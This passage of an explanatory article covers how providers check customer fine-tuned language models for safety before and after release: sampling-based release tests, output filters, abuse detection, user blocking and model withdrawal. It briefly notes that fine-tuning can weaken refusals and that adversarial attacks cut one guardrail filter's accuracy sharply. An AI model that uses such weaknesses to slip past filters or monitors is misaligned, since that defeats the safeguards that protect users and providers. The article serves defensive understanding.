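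*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a much larger test, with about 700,000 samples. If no new type of bad behaviour appeared at least ten times, the researchers could rule out any new type with a rate above about 0.003%. This assumes that their search missed no type that common and that no more than ten new types existed. A provider is unlikely to run a test of that size on every customer's model, but it could use a short test for most jobs and a longer one for those with many rejected refusals or a result close to the limit.

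### What remains after release

A model that passes may still give harmful answers. At a true rate of 1%, 10,000 harmful requests would produce about 100 of them.

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. Because the filter is a separate model, the customer's preference pairs can't weaken it. OpenAI's moderation service is free, and developers can get moderation scores for the prompt and the answer in the same request that generates the answer. But filters block some good answers and can slow down the rest. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back a streamed answer until an additional check has finished. Filters can also be much less accurate on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that the accuracy of one filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

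Abuse detection looks for patterns across many requests, so it can reveal a customer whose individual requests seem innocent. AWS runs automated checks of this kind on Nova Forge models without storing the prompts or answers. This protects customers' privacy, but AWS can't go back and read what a model wrote when a customer disputes a flag. This kind of detection also works only after some harmful answers have reached users.

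Providers can act against people as well as models. OpenAI may block an individual user of a customer's product if it is highly confident that the user committed a violation, and an organization with repeated violations can lose access altogether. Blocking one user doesn't affect the customer's other users, but a mistaken block is serious because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual.

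The provider can also withdraw the model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it allows itself to move faster for safety reasons. If a tuned model's refusals have weakened, the provider may need to stop serving it the same day. That prevents further harmful answers but can't undo earlier ones, and an honest customer may lose a working product without warning. If a service lets customers download the trained weights, the provider can't withdraw the model, and the release test is the last check it controls.
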